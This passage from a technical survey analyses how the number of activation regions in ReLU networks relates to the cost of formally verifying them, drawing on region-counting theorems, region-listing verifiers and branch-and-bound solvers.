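The theorem allows weights and biases to be correlated, so it could also cover trained networks. But nothing guarantees that C_grad and C_bias stay moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks and counted their regions. Their program adds neurons one at a time and keeps a list of the regions found so far. For each new neuron, it checks the sign of the neuron's sum at the corners of every region. If the signs differ within a region, the neuron's boundary crosses that region and the program splits it.

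| Training task | Where they counted | Predicted regions | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, several architectures | Planes through the origin and two training images | N²/2 | Slight fall, then recovery |
| MNIST with some labels randomised, three layers of 32 | Lines through the origin and one training image | 96 | Slight rise |
| Random points in a plane with random binary labels, three layers of 32 | The input plane itself | 4,608 | Rise by a small factor |

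MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, so these networks have 784 inputs. The counts are averages over ten training runs with five planes each for the first task, and over 40 runs with 100 lines each for the second. The prediction of 4,608 is 96²/2, slightly below the exact 4,657 for a single hidden layer.

Hanin and Rolnick chose random labels because memorising them requires a function that changes direction often, so extra regions should help. The networks gained regions as they memorised more, except on the hardest version of the random-points task, where training essentially failed. In one test with 5,000 random points, Hanin and Rolnick varied the learning rate and the initial scale of the weights. No learning rate raised the number of regions beyond a small multiple of its initial value, and the scale of the weights made little difference.

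Another reviewer for NeurIPS noted that the trained networks had more regions than predicted and that the submitted draft did not explain why. The excess is small compared with what the architecture allows. Even if the count on the plane were several times 4,608, it would be hundreds of times smaller than the 17 million regions that hand-chosen weights can produce.

The totals also don't show where the regions lie, which matters for a proof about inputs near a particular image. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by c moves all the boundaries c times as far from the origin without changing their number. Their networks started with biases of only about 0.001, so at the start of training most of the boundaries on a line from the origin to an image must lie close to the origin, well short of the image. A proof about small changes to that image could involve very few of the line's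 96 or so regions.

### Exact counts and later work

The counting program works in any number of dimensions, but it slows down as the number of regions grows. Stargalla and colleagues show that exact counting is hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more, even approximating the count is hard. The hard one-layer cases must have weights in special positions, because the hyperplane formula gives the count immediately for a layer in general position. For some definitions of a region, Stargalla and colleagues also give a counting method that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it is not necessarily fast.

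Researchers still use low-dimensional pictures. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* maps regions onto a two-dimensional grid of inputs and describes each by its volume, eccentricity and number of boundaries.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) looks at region counts because engineers sometimes place a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem, and the number of regions affects how much computation the problem takes. The paper notes that trained networks typically have fewer regions than the theoretical bounds allow and that training choices change the number and size of regions. It also cites an analysis of trained networks in which many nearby regions had similar linear functions. A proof could cover such regions with one case and lose little tightness, so even an exact count may greatly overstate the number of cases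 needed.

### From a plane to 784 dimensions

A plane through input space can miss nearly all of a network's activation regions. The MNIST network with three layers of 32 neurons has 784 inputs, so its 32 first-layer weight vectors can be linearly independent, as random ones are. In that case, all 2³² first-layer patterns occur somewhere in the input space, and each belongs to at least one complete activation pattern. The input space then contains at least 4.3 billion activation regions, while an average plane through it crosses about 4,600.

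The theorem does not help here. With 96 neurons and 784 inputs, its second branch applies, and the bound of 2⁹⁶ is the number of possible on/off lists. For a larger network with 10,000 neurons and T = 1, the first branch applies and gives a bound of about 10¹²⁰⁵ regions per unit of volume. That is far below 2^10,000, which is about 10³⁰¹⁰, but it is still more cases than any proof could check.

Proofs about image classifiers usually concern a small box around one image, which contains fewer regions than the whole space. But the box extends in all 784 dimensions, and the theorem covers only cubes above a minimum size. The theorem also gives an average over random networks, so it can't serve as a step in a proof about one particular network, though it can suggest how much work such a proof might take when there are few inputs.

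### A verifier that cites the theorem

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw on this work in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* to explain why their method needs few steps. They designed it for Ising machines, hardware for searching over many on/off variables. The method picks an activation pattern and uses a linear program to test whether any input in the box produces it. If one does, the method finds the worst output for that pattern and excludes the pattern from the search. If none does, it adds a rule that excludes this pattern and others that are impossible for the same reason.

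Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the number of impossible proposals is at most the number of realised patterns times a polynomial in the network's size. The method is therefore efficient only if few patterns are realised. As evidence that few are, they cite Hanin and Rolnick for an average of order Nⁿ, but they leave out the 2^N branch of that result. The omitted branch applies to their MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 96 ReLU neurons.

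They used that network to measure how compactly their method encodes a problem, and tested the speed of the search on a much smaller network. The smaller network has three layers of eight neurons and classifies banknotes as genuine or forged from four measurements. Because it has only four inputs, the polynomial branch applies.

| Count for the banknote network | Number |
|---|---|
| On/off lists for 24 neurons | 16,777,216 |
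| Upper limit for any weights, taking the layers one at a time | 4,330,747 |
| Estimate for typical weights, from the hyperplane formula | 12,951 |
| Average proposals per test input, smallest boxes | 3 |

The smallest boxes let each measurement, scaled from 0 to 1, change by up to 0.02. The network was robust in 93 of the 100 boxes, meaning that no input in the box changed the classification. The method can confirm robustness only after proposing every realised pattern, so the robust boxes contained about three patterns each on average. The gap between 12,951 and 3 comes from the size of the boxes, which the theorem does not cover. Li and colleagues also cite the small boxes, along with interval bounds that fix many neurons in advance, and their measurements support this explanation much better than the appeal to typical region counts.

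With the new rules, the method averaged 230 proposals and 1.4 seconds per test input in boxes that allow changes of 0.12, compared with 1,578 proposals and 20.6 seconds with standard rules. The new rules rely on Helly's theorem: if a finite collection of convex sets in n dimensions has no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of those sets have no point in common. So with four inputs, once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, at most five neurons in one layer are enough to show that a pattern is impossible.

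A rule about the first layer removes at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, on/off lists. Li and colleagues state this minimum for every rule, but it holds only for those about the first layer. A rule about the second layer applies only when all eight first-layer neurons have the states for which the method derived it, so it may remove as few as 2,048 lists. A rule about the third layer may remove as few as eight.

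### Inputs with few active features

Region counts are manageable in a few dimensions, and sparse features confine the inputs to low-dimensional slices. The number of active-feature sets alone doesn't bound the number of activation patterns, but we can derive a bound from the hyperplane formula if we also know the number of neurons.

Suppose each input is a weighted sum of n feature directions, with at most k features active. Choose any k features. The inputs that use only these features lie in a slice with at most k dimensions, and there are C(n, k) such slices. If the network has one hidden layer of N neurons, their N hyperplanes cut each slice into at most R(N, k) regions. The number of open activation regions (those without their boundaries) that contain at least one of these inputs is therefore at most

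C(n, k) × [C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k)].

Suppose a network has 96 neurons and 100 features, with at most two features active at once. There are 4,950 pairs of features and at most 4,657 activation patterns per pair, which gives at most about 23 million cases. Without the limit on active features, all 2⁹⁶ patterns could occur.

How close the bound is to the actual count depends on which neurons read which features. For the earlier network of ten neurons that all read one feature, the bound is 11, and ten patterns occur. For the network of twenty neurons that read one feature each, with at most three features active, the bound is 1,540,140, but only 1,351 patterns occur. Three active features affect only three neurons there, and the other seventeen stay off. If each feature affects at most r neurons, we can replace N in the formula with kr, which lowers the bound for this network to 1,140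 × 8 = 9,120. This doesn't improve the bound when each feature affects most of the neurons.

A deep network restricted to one slice is a ReLU network with k inputs, so the layer-by-layer limit applies. For three layers of 32 neurons and k = 2, the limit is 148 million regions per slice, or about 7 × 10¹¹ over all 4,950 slices. The MNIST experiments suggest that the typical number is much lower. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on planes that pass through the origin, like these slices, but they defined each plane by two images instead of two features. If planes defined by features also intersect about 4,608 regions each, the total is again about 23 million.

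The bound quickly becomes useless as more features are active. For a dictionary of 1,536 features with ten active and a single layer of 96 neurons, it is about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which is more than the number of possible activation patterns for those neurons.

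## Networks verified one region at a time

A program that lists a network's activation regions can also prove a linear property of the network by solving one linear program per region to decide whether the property holds there. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) built such a method in *DISCO Verification* and timed it against solvers that check the same property without listing the regions.

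### How DISCO lists and checks regions

DISCO starts with a box of permitted inputs, written as a list of linear constraints. It then takes the ReLU neurons one at a time, beginning with the first layer. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to check whether any input that satisfies the current list turns the neuron on and whether any turns it off. If only one state is possible, DISCO adds that state to the list as a constraint. If both are possible, it copies the list, adds one state to each copy and continues with each copy separately.

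After the last neuron, each list describes one activation region. DISCO replaces every ReLU with the linear function it computes in that region and checks the property there. Both stages can run in parallel.

The copies form a tree with one leaf for each region. If N neurons produce R regions, DISCO solves at most 2NR linear programs to find the regions and then R verification problems. It stops branching at impossible states, so the amount of work depends on the number of patterns that occur in the box rather than on all 2^N on/off lists.

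DISCO's running time measures the work of finding a proof, but checking the proof could take less computation. For each impossible state, Farkas's lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, and the proof could record that sum. A checker would then only need to multiply and add. The proof would still need an entry for every region, so its length would grow with R.

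### Multiplication and obstacle detection

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested DISCO on two artificial tasks. In the first, a network with three hidden layers multiplies n numbers between 0.5 and 2. The smallest type of network, "simple", has layers of 2n, n and n/2 neurons. The largest, "super", has layers of 4n, 2n and n neurons, which makes 35 neurons when n is 5. In the second task, a network detects whether the lower half of an image contains an obstacle, shown as white pixels. The images are 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, and the networks have two hidden layers with about 18 or 36 neurons in total.

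A linear program cannot express a product of several variables, so the property for multiplication is only a linear lower bound on the true product. For two numbers x and y, the bound is x + y − 3/2, which equals the product when x = ½ and y = 2 but is ½ too low when both are 1. A network could therefore satisfy the property and still multiply badly. The obstacle property is exact. It requires the output to be above zero for every image with an obstacle in the lower half and below zero for every image without one.

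Most of the multiplication networks had ten to a hundred times fewer regions than the bound that Girard-Satabin and colleagues take from Hanin and Rolnick. For the network with N = 35 neurons and n = 5 inputs, the estimate Nⁿ/n! is about 440,000, compared with 3.4 × 10¹⁰ on/off lists. They found that the number of regions still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which is consistent with a bound that is polynomial in N for a fixed number of inputs, because their larger networks also have more inputs. In the "super" networks N is 7n, so each extra input eventually multiplies the estimate by about 19.

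The table gives some of the running times in seconds. "Unsplit" means that a solver checked the property without a list of regions.

| Network | Unsplit | Checking regions | Listing regions | DISCO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers, super | 0.77 | 0.15 | 2.69 | 2.83 |
| 4 numbers, super | 5.43 | 0.71 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 5 numbers, super | 0.10 | 16.2 | 381 | 398 |
| 7 numbers, simple | 0.05 | 16.8 | 227 | 244 |
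| 8 numbers, simple | 0.05 | 1.65 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| 5 × 5 image | 132 | 23.7 | 0.86 | 24.6 |
| 7 × 7 image | over 10,000 | 1,393 | 15.4 | about 1,400 |

The full results cover 25 multiplication networks. For seven of them, checking the regions took less time than running the unsplit solver, but DISCO was slower for all 25 after counting the time to list the regions. In the multiplication rows above, listing the regions took 13 to 24 times as long as checking them, as one would expect if finding each region takes dozens of small linear programs and checking it takes only one.

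The unsplit solver's times don't rise with the number of regions. In the "super" networks, listing the regions took 29 times as long for five numbers as for four, yet the unsplit solver was about fifty times faster on the five-number network. Part of the reason may be that the unsplit solver stops as soon as it finds a violation, while DISCO waits for the result from every region. This makes DISCO look slower than it needs to be when the property is false.

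The choice of solver may explain why DISCO won on both image networks. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that is good at avoiding unnecessary splits, for the multiplication networks, and z3, a general-purpose logic solver, for the image networks. DISCO may have gained its advantage by taking over work that z3 does slowly. They suggest instead that splitting helps more on the image networks because these have many more regions. The listing times make that less likely, since the regions of the 5 × 5 network took 0.86 seconds to list, less than for 17 of the 25 multiplication networks.

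The same list of regions can also be used to check more than one property. For the "super" network with four numbers, making the list takes 13.1 seconds and having it saves 4.7 seconds per check, so using it would save time overall after three properties of similar difficulty.

A theorem about average performance may not require checking every region. Girard-Satabin and colleagues found that, for some networks, a very small number of regions contained almost 70 per cent of 10,000 random inputs. A proof could check those regions and assume the worst possible performance in the others. It would also need a proven figure for each region's probability, since a sample gives only an estimate.

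### Training for fewer regions

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of regions by changing how they trained the networks. They used maximum margin regularisation, which penalises training inputs that lie close to a region's boundary. If d is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region, the training loss gains the term

max(0, 1 − d/γ),

where γ sets how much distance is enough. Training then tends to push boundaries away from the data, which can leave fewer of them inside the box.

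Girard-Satabin and colleagues report that training with the penalty reduced the number of regions by a factor of ten to a hundred in some cases and shortened verification. But in their table of running times, which compares eight networks trained with and without the penalty, the time to list the regions fell for only two networks and rose for the other six. It dropped from 227 to 15.6 seconds for the "simple" network with seven numbers, but rose from 0.66 to 16.9 seconds for a "big" network with four. The choice of networks may explain some of this. They timed the most accurate networks, and they found that the penalty tends to reduce accuracy, so these may be the networks it affected least.

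### Methods whose cost follows the region count

A method that visits every region must take longer as the number of regions grows, but the time per region can vary too. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that verification takes time polynomial in the number of neurons for two kinds of network when the number of inputs is fixed. One kind has a single hidden layer. The other is the two-level lattice network, which starts from N linear functions of the input, takes the smallest value in each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of the M values.

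The output of a lattice network can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. N linear functions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the hyperplanes where each pair is equal divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. The algorithm lists the regions and, in each one, solves a linear program for every constraint on the output. Excluding the time to solve each linear program, the bound on its running time grows as N^(2n+3) for n inputs, so the exponent is 7 for two inputs and 19 for eight.

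Ferlez and Shoukry tested the algorithm on random lattice networks with two inputs and between 8 and 64 linear functions. The time to list the regions grew almost exactly in proportion to their number. Sixty-four functions give 2,016 lines, which can divide the plane into about two million regions.

A proof may need far fewer cases than that. Suppose we want to show that the output of a lattice network never exceeds a value c. The output exceeds c only if every function in at least one group exceeds c at the same input. One linear program per group can rule this out, so 64 linear programs are enough for a network with 64 groups. The region count predicts very well how much computation the listing algorithm needs, but it overstates the work needed for this theorem by a factor of about thirty thousand.

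In *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) report region counts alongside verification times. Their networks control a physical system, and the property to prove is that the system never leaves a safe set of states. By Nagumo's theorem, this holds if the system moves inward or along the boundary at every point on the set's boundary. The regions divide this boundary into pieces. Within each region, the direction of motion is a linear function of the state, so checking the corners of each piece is enough. Regions that don't touch the boundary can be skipped.

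The first three rows below are for a mobile robot in a plane, and the other four are for wagons connected by springs. The robot's neurons use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Its graph still changes slope at zero, as a ReLU's does.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Seconds | Seconds per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 125 | 28 | 0.22 |
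| 2 | 128 | 477 | 307 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 512 | 1,835 | 4,541 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 37 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 253 | 62 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 16 | 1,937 | 384 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 16 | 8,120 | 1,629 | 0.20 |

With 16 neurons, the number of regions grows 219-fold as the inputs increase from two to eight, but the time per region hardly changes, so the region count predicts the total time very well. When the number of inputs stays at two and the network grows from 32 to 512 neurons, each region also takes longer, and the total time grows 162-fold while the number of regions grows only 15-fold. For these robot networks, the number of regions times the number of neurons predicts the total time much better than the number of regions alone. This makes sense because each neuron can add a constraint to the description of a region.

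All of these lattice, controller and multiplication networks have between two and eight inputs. Geometric robustness methods can handle images with 784 pixels because they visit only the regions near one image. GeoCert, a method that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, starts in the region that contains the image and moves outward. In each region it visits, it computes the distance to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, if there is one, and the distance to each neighbouring region. It then visits the closest unvisited region. It stops when that region is farther away than the required radius or than the nearest point found so far where the answer changes.

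Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, show that the computation such methods need is at most a constant times the number of activation regions times the computation needed to solve one convex program (a kind of optimisation problem that includes linear programs). Their method, LayerCert, first explores the regions that the first layer creates, then divides each of these by the second layer's neurons, and so on. They prove that, under mild conditions, its basic version never needs more convex programs than GeoCert. The programs for early layers are also smaller, because they leave out the later neurons.

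They compared the methods on 12 networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, using 100 images and allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The averages for three of the networks were as follows.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert: programs | GeoCert: seconds | LayerCert with bounds: programs | LayerCert with bounds: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 488 | 22.9 | 117 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers of 20 | 3,298 | 212 | 613 | 22.6 |
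| 4 layers of 30 | 18 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.56 |

The largest of these three networks took by far the least time to verify, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of verification time here. The number of programs is a better one, though GeoCert's average time per program varied from about 0.05 to 0.41 seconds across the 12 networks. The last two columns are for a version of LayerCert that also computes bounds that are quick to calculate. If these bounds show that the answer cannot change anywhere in a region of an early layer, LayerCert discards that region without dividing it further, which can remove many complete activation patterns at once.

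### Partial patterns

When LayerCert discards such a region, it has fixed the neurons of the early layers and left the later ones free. More generally, a partial pattern fixes any chosen set of neurons, each as on or off, and leaves the rest free. The inputs that match the pattern form a union of activation regions. This union may not be convex if the pattern fixes neurons in a later layer and leaves earlier ones free.

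In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) use decision trees to find partial patterns. They run many inputs through a network, record which neurons in a chosen layer are on, and train a tree to predict some property of the output from these states. Each path to a leaf that predicts the property gives a pattern, which fixes the states of only the neurons tested along that path. The paths tend to be short, so each pattern covers many inputs. A single call to a verifier can then check whether every input with the pattern has the property. If the verifier finds a counterexample, one option is to add it to the data and retrain the tree. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool for inferring such properties and a first investigation of models that process both images and text.

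*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses patterns that span all the layers and stand for a whole class of inputs. In one example, a network with six neurons sorts 20 points in a plane into two classes. Of the ten points in the first class, eight produce the pattern on, off, off, on, off, on. The other two produce the same pattern except that the second neuron is on. The class pattern therefore leaves the second neuron free and fixes the other five.

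For larger networks, the pattern fixes a neuron's state if that state is the same for at least a chosen share of the class's training images. Lowering this threshold fixes more neurons, so fewer images match the whole pattern. The table shows the effect for the digit 1 in MNIST.

| Agreement needed to fix a neuron | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern, out of 1,135 | Test images of other digits that follow it |
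|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At the 99 per cent threshold, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The theorem applies to 84 per cent of the test images of 1. The usual theorems about small boxes around training images covered no test images, because images of the same digit differ by much more than the width of the boxes.

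The pattern makes such a strong theorem possible, but it also excludes difficult inputs. Geng and colleagues took images for which the network was known to fail under small changes, and considered only the inputs in the box around each image that also follow its class pattern. For six of seven MNIST images, they could then prove that the label never changes for these inputs, even if each pixel moves by up to 0.3. The inputs that fool the network are still in the box, but the theorem doesn't cover them because they don't follow the pattern. Applying the guarantee to a new image requires running the network to confirm that the image follows the pattern, which takes little computation.

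### Fixing as few neurons as possible

A pattern that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs but is harder to prove anything about. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the most general patterns for which a verifier can still complete the proof. Its most thorough method starts with a class pattern, frees one neuron at a time and runs the verifier after each change. The neuron stays free unless the proof fails or takes more than five minutes.

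| | Breast cancer, label 0 | MNIST, digit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the network | 128 | 1,024 |
| Neurons fixed at first | 102 | 751 |
| Neurons fixed at the end | 31 | 480 |
| Test inputs covered at first | 81.4% | 71.5% |
| Test inputs covered at the end | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Estimated growth in input volume | 10⁵ times | 10⁸ times |
| Verifier calls | 102 | 751 |

A faster method frees neurons in random groups. For the digit 0, it needed 33 calls and produced a pattern that fixed 532 neurons and covered 93 per cent of the test images. A third method keeps the neurons whose states differ between the class pattern and inputs that fool the network. It also worked on the last layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier, where the patterns excluded every fooling image that Geng and colleagues generated. This result comes from testing rather than proof because verifiers can't yet handle a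 network of that size.

The growth in volume is less dramatic than it looks. To calculate the volume, the method starts from a training image inside the pattern's region, measures how far it can change each pixel on its own before the pattern breaks, and multiplies the resulting widths. The box with these widths may extend beyond the region or miss much of it. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a volume 10⁸ times larger corresponds to widths only about 2.4 per cent larger on average. The share of test images covered is better evidence that the final pattern is more useful.

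The final theorem for the digit 0 has one case, but this case leaves 544 neurons free. Their states can form about 6 × 10¹⁶³ on/off lists, though most of these may never occur. Marabou has to account for the free neurons and may split on many of them. The 751 calls belong to the search for the pattern, so they don't count towards the work of checking the proof. That work happens in the last successful call, and the count of one case doesn't show how much there is.

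### Partial patterns and features

A class pattern resembles a feature in some ways. It stands for a property that people recognise, such as being a handwritten 1, and images that look quite different can share it. Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. A class pattern is also easier to detect than a feature, because detecting it doesn't require training a dictionary first.

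But unlike a feature, which has a strength, a class pattern is either present or absent. Features also combine freely, and a few active ones together describe an input. At the 99 per cent threshold, Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. The ten digits therefore give at most ten cases, and the proofs don't cover inputs that follow no pattern. A proof that uses features gains its advantage by reusing what it establishes about each feature across many combinations, but these class patterns can't be combined.

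Class patterns are also hard to interpret. Between 83 and 91 per cent of the neurons in each digit's pattern at this threshold are also in the pattern of some other digit, so most of them don't single out one class. The later paper leaves the meaning of individual neurons to future work. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) objects that a mined activation pattern belongs to one network, while specifications based on knowledge of the task can apply to other networks and can be checked by experts. A feature direction also belongs to one network, but the property it represents may apply to others.

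Partial patterns that fix a single neuron can correspond much more closely to features. In the earlier network, where each of the twenty neurons read one feature, all 40 of the proof's cases were such patterns. With at most three active features, the case where neuron 1 is on covers 191 of the 1,351 complete patterns, and the case where it is off covers the other 1,160. The proof then adds up errors across cases, as a proof about single features would.

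Superposition weakens the connection between a neuron's state and a feature. In the network that stores three features in a plane, neuron 1 is on only if feature 1 is present. But it is off when the features have strengths (0.4, 1, 0), even though feature 1 is present. The case where neuron 1 is off therefore includes inputs with and without feature 1.

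## Image classifiers verified by splitting on neurons

An image classifier with thousands of neurons has too many regions to list, so verifiers use branch and bound, splitting on a neuron only where a bound is too loose.

### Bounding every neuron

The verifier usually has to prove that the label stays the same when each pixel of one image varies within a small range. It starts by finding the range of each first-layer neuron's weighted sum. The sum is smallest when every pixel with a positive weight takes its lowest permitted value and every pixel with a negative weight takes its highest. Swapping the two gives the largest sum. If both ends of the range are positive, the neuron is always on, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with y = x. If both are negative, the verifier replaces the ReLU with zero. Both kinds of neuron are called stable. If the range includes zero, the neuron is unstable,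 and the verifier replaces its ReLU with a relaxation.

Interval arithmetic of this kind is exact for the first layer but becomes too loose in later layers, because it treats the previous layer's outputs as if they could vary independently. A linear program gives a tighter range by minimising and maximising the neuron's sum subject to all the inequalities collected so far, but it takes longer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, therefore use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for neurons whose intervals include zero.

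At the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all these bounds are positive, the proof is complete with a single case. If any is not, the linear program gives an input that the relaxed network mislabels, and the verifier runs the real network on it. If the real network also mislabels it, the theorem is false. Otherwise, the relaxation was too loose, and the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one subproblem and off in the other.

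### A ReLU with inputs from −1 to 2

Suppose a neuron's sum x can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. The graph of y = ReLU(x) then consists of two line segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (2, 2). The triangle relaxation fills in the triangle with these three corners:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ⅔(x + 1).

The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to ⅔. For a general range from l to u, the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l) and the largest error is −lu/(u − l).

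Splitting removes this error. If x ≤ 0, then y = 0, and if x ≥ 0, then y = x. Each half is an exact line segment that excludes the triangle's interior. Each half also adds a constraint on x, which may narrow the ranges of other neurons.

The size of the triangle depends on the bounds as well as the neuron. If a cruder method gives the range as −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 2, the largest error rises from ⅔ to 1 for the same network. The error also depends on the relaxation. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, uses the upper limit y ≤ u in place of the sloping line, which allows an error of 2 for the range from −1 to 2.

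Tjeng and colleagues write the same neuron with an on/off variable a, which must be 0 or 1. They require y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + (1 − a) and y ≤ 2a. Setting a to 1 forces y = x, and setting it to 0 forces y = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, these inequalities describe exactly the triangle above. A solver for mixed integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers) can therefore start with the triangles and split on a where necessary.

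An unstable neuron does not always require a split. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two inputs between −2 and 2. Its two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the inputs, and the network outputs minus their total. The theorem to prove is that the output always exceeds −5. Both neurons are unstable, since s ranges from −4 to 4, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −8. The triangles give the neurons upper bounds of (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2, which add up to 4 for every s. The output is therefore at least −4, which is its exact minimum, so one case is enough to prove the theorem.

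### How many subproblems a proof can need

U unstable neurons have 2^U possible combinations of on and off. Once a subproblem fixes the state of every unstable neuron, the network is linear and the bound is exact, so branch and bound on neurons ends after at most 2^U final subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) states without proof that any exact method that distinguishes on from off needs on the order of 2^U subproblems in the worst case.

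We can prove a slightly weaker version for the triangle relaxation. Suppose a network has 20 inputs between −1 and 2, each feeding two identical neurons. The network adds the first neuron in each pair and subtracts the second, so its output is always zero. The relaxation bounds the two neurons in a pair separately. At an input of 0, it allows the first to output 0 and the second ⅔, so each unsplit pair reduces the lower bound on the network's output by ⅔. Splitting either neuron fixes the sign of the input and makes the relaxation exact for both.

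| Lower bound to prove | Pairs that each subproblem must split | Final subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | 0 | 1 |
| −7 | 10 | 1,024 |
| −½ | 20 | 1,048,576 |

No splitting order can improve on these numbers. To prove −½, every final subproblem must fix the signs of all 20 inputs, which have 2²⁰ combinations. The network has U = 40 unstable neurons in each row, so the last row needs at least 2^(U/2) subproblems. A proof that handled each pair separately and added up the results would need only 40 cases, and one that compared the weights of the neurons in each pair would need no splits.

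The same example shows why verifiers often visit far fewer than 2^U subproblems. They stop splitting once the remaining error is smaller than the margin by which the theorem holds. A subproblem with d of the U neurons fixed covers 2^(U−d) on/off lists, and fixing one neuron can make others stable.

### Two networks with the same architecture

Tjeng and colleagues measured verification times on the MNIST digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The networks came from several kinds of robust training, which aims to keep the label unchanged when the image changes slightly. Some of these methods minimise a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss, computed from a linear or semidefinite relaxation. Others train on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool the network. The table gives averages per test image.

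| Network and training | ReLUs | Not provably stable | Labels ruled out early | Subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 8.2 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 750 | 135.7 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 87 | 3.7 |
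| One layer of 500, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312.4 |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but one takes about 39 times as long to verify as the other. Tjeng and colleagues describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, which overstates it somewhat. The slower network has 4.5 times as many neurons that the verifier cannot prove stable. It also has more labels left for the main search. Before that search, the verifier rules out any label whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label. This removes 6.57 labels on average in the faster network and 3.14 in the slower one.

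The number of subproblems varied widely between images, which the averages don't show. In the slower network, at least half of the images needed no splitting, while one led to 50,360 subproblems. That is still far fewer than 2⁵⁴⁶ (about 10¹⁶⁴), although the solver reached its 20-minute limit before settling some images.

Tjeng and colleagues conclude that verification time correlates more strongly with the number of neurons not provably stable, and with the number of labels not yet ruled out, than with the total number of neurons. Their full results cover eleven combinations of network and box size, including two networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Ranking the eleven combinations by each quantity tests the claim. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

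| Quantity | Rank correlation with mean time |
|---|---|
| All ReLUs | 0.25 |
| ReLUs not provably stable | 0.67 |
| Labels not ruled out early | 0.15 |
| Subproblems explored | 0.65 |

The results for the eleven networks support the claim about unstable neurons but not the one about labels. The rank correlation between time and remaining labels is 0.7 for the five networks in the earlier table, but this pattern seems to come from the small selection. Eleven networks is still a small sample, and several of them share an architecture.

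There are also large exceptions. A residual network for CIFAR-10 had 1,906 neurons that were not provably stable and took 15 seconds per image. The network with one layer of 500 had only 298 such neurons but took 312 seconds per image. That time would be longer without the time limit, which cut off about 16 per cent of that network's images.

The number of subproblems predicts time no better than the number of unstable neurons does, because the time includes computing the bounds before any splitting. For the faster of the two small convolutional networks, computing the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. The large convolutional network needed only eight subproblems per image on average, but bounding its 48,064 neurons took a long time.

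### Changing the bounds but not the network

The networks differ in many ways, so a correlation across them can't show what causes the splitting. Tjeng and colleagues came closer to an explanation with an experiment in which they removed one part of the verifier at a time and kept the faster small convolutional network, the images and the boxes fixed.

| Version of the verifier | Mean subproblems | Mean seconds |
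|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Neuron ranges computed for all valid images, not just the box | 650 | 58 |
| Symmetric ranges, from −M to M | 1,279 | 4,598 |

The third row excludes about an hour of preparation, which the verifier does once for all images. In the fourth row, M is the larger of −l and u, so a range from −1 to 2 becomes −2 to 2.

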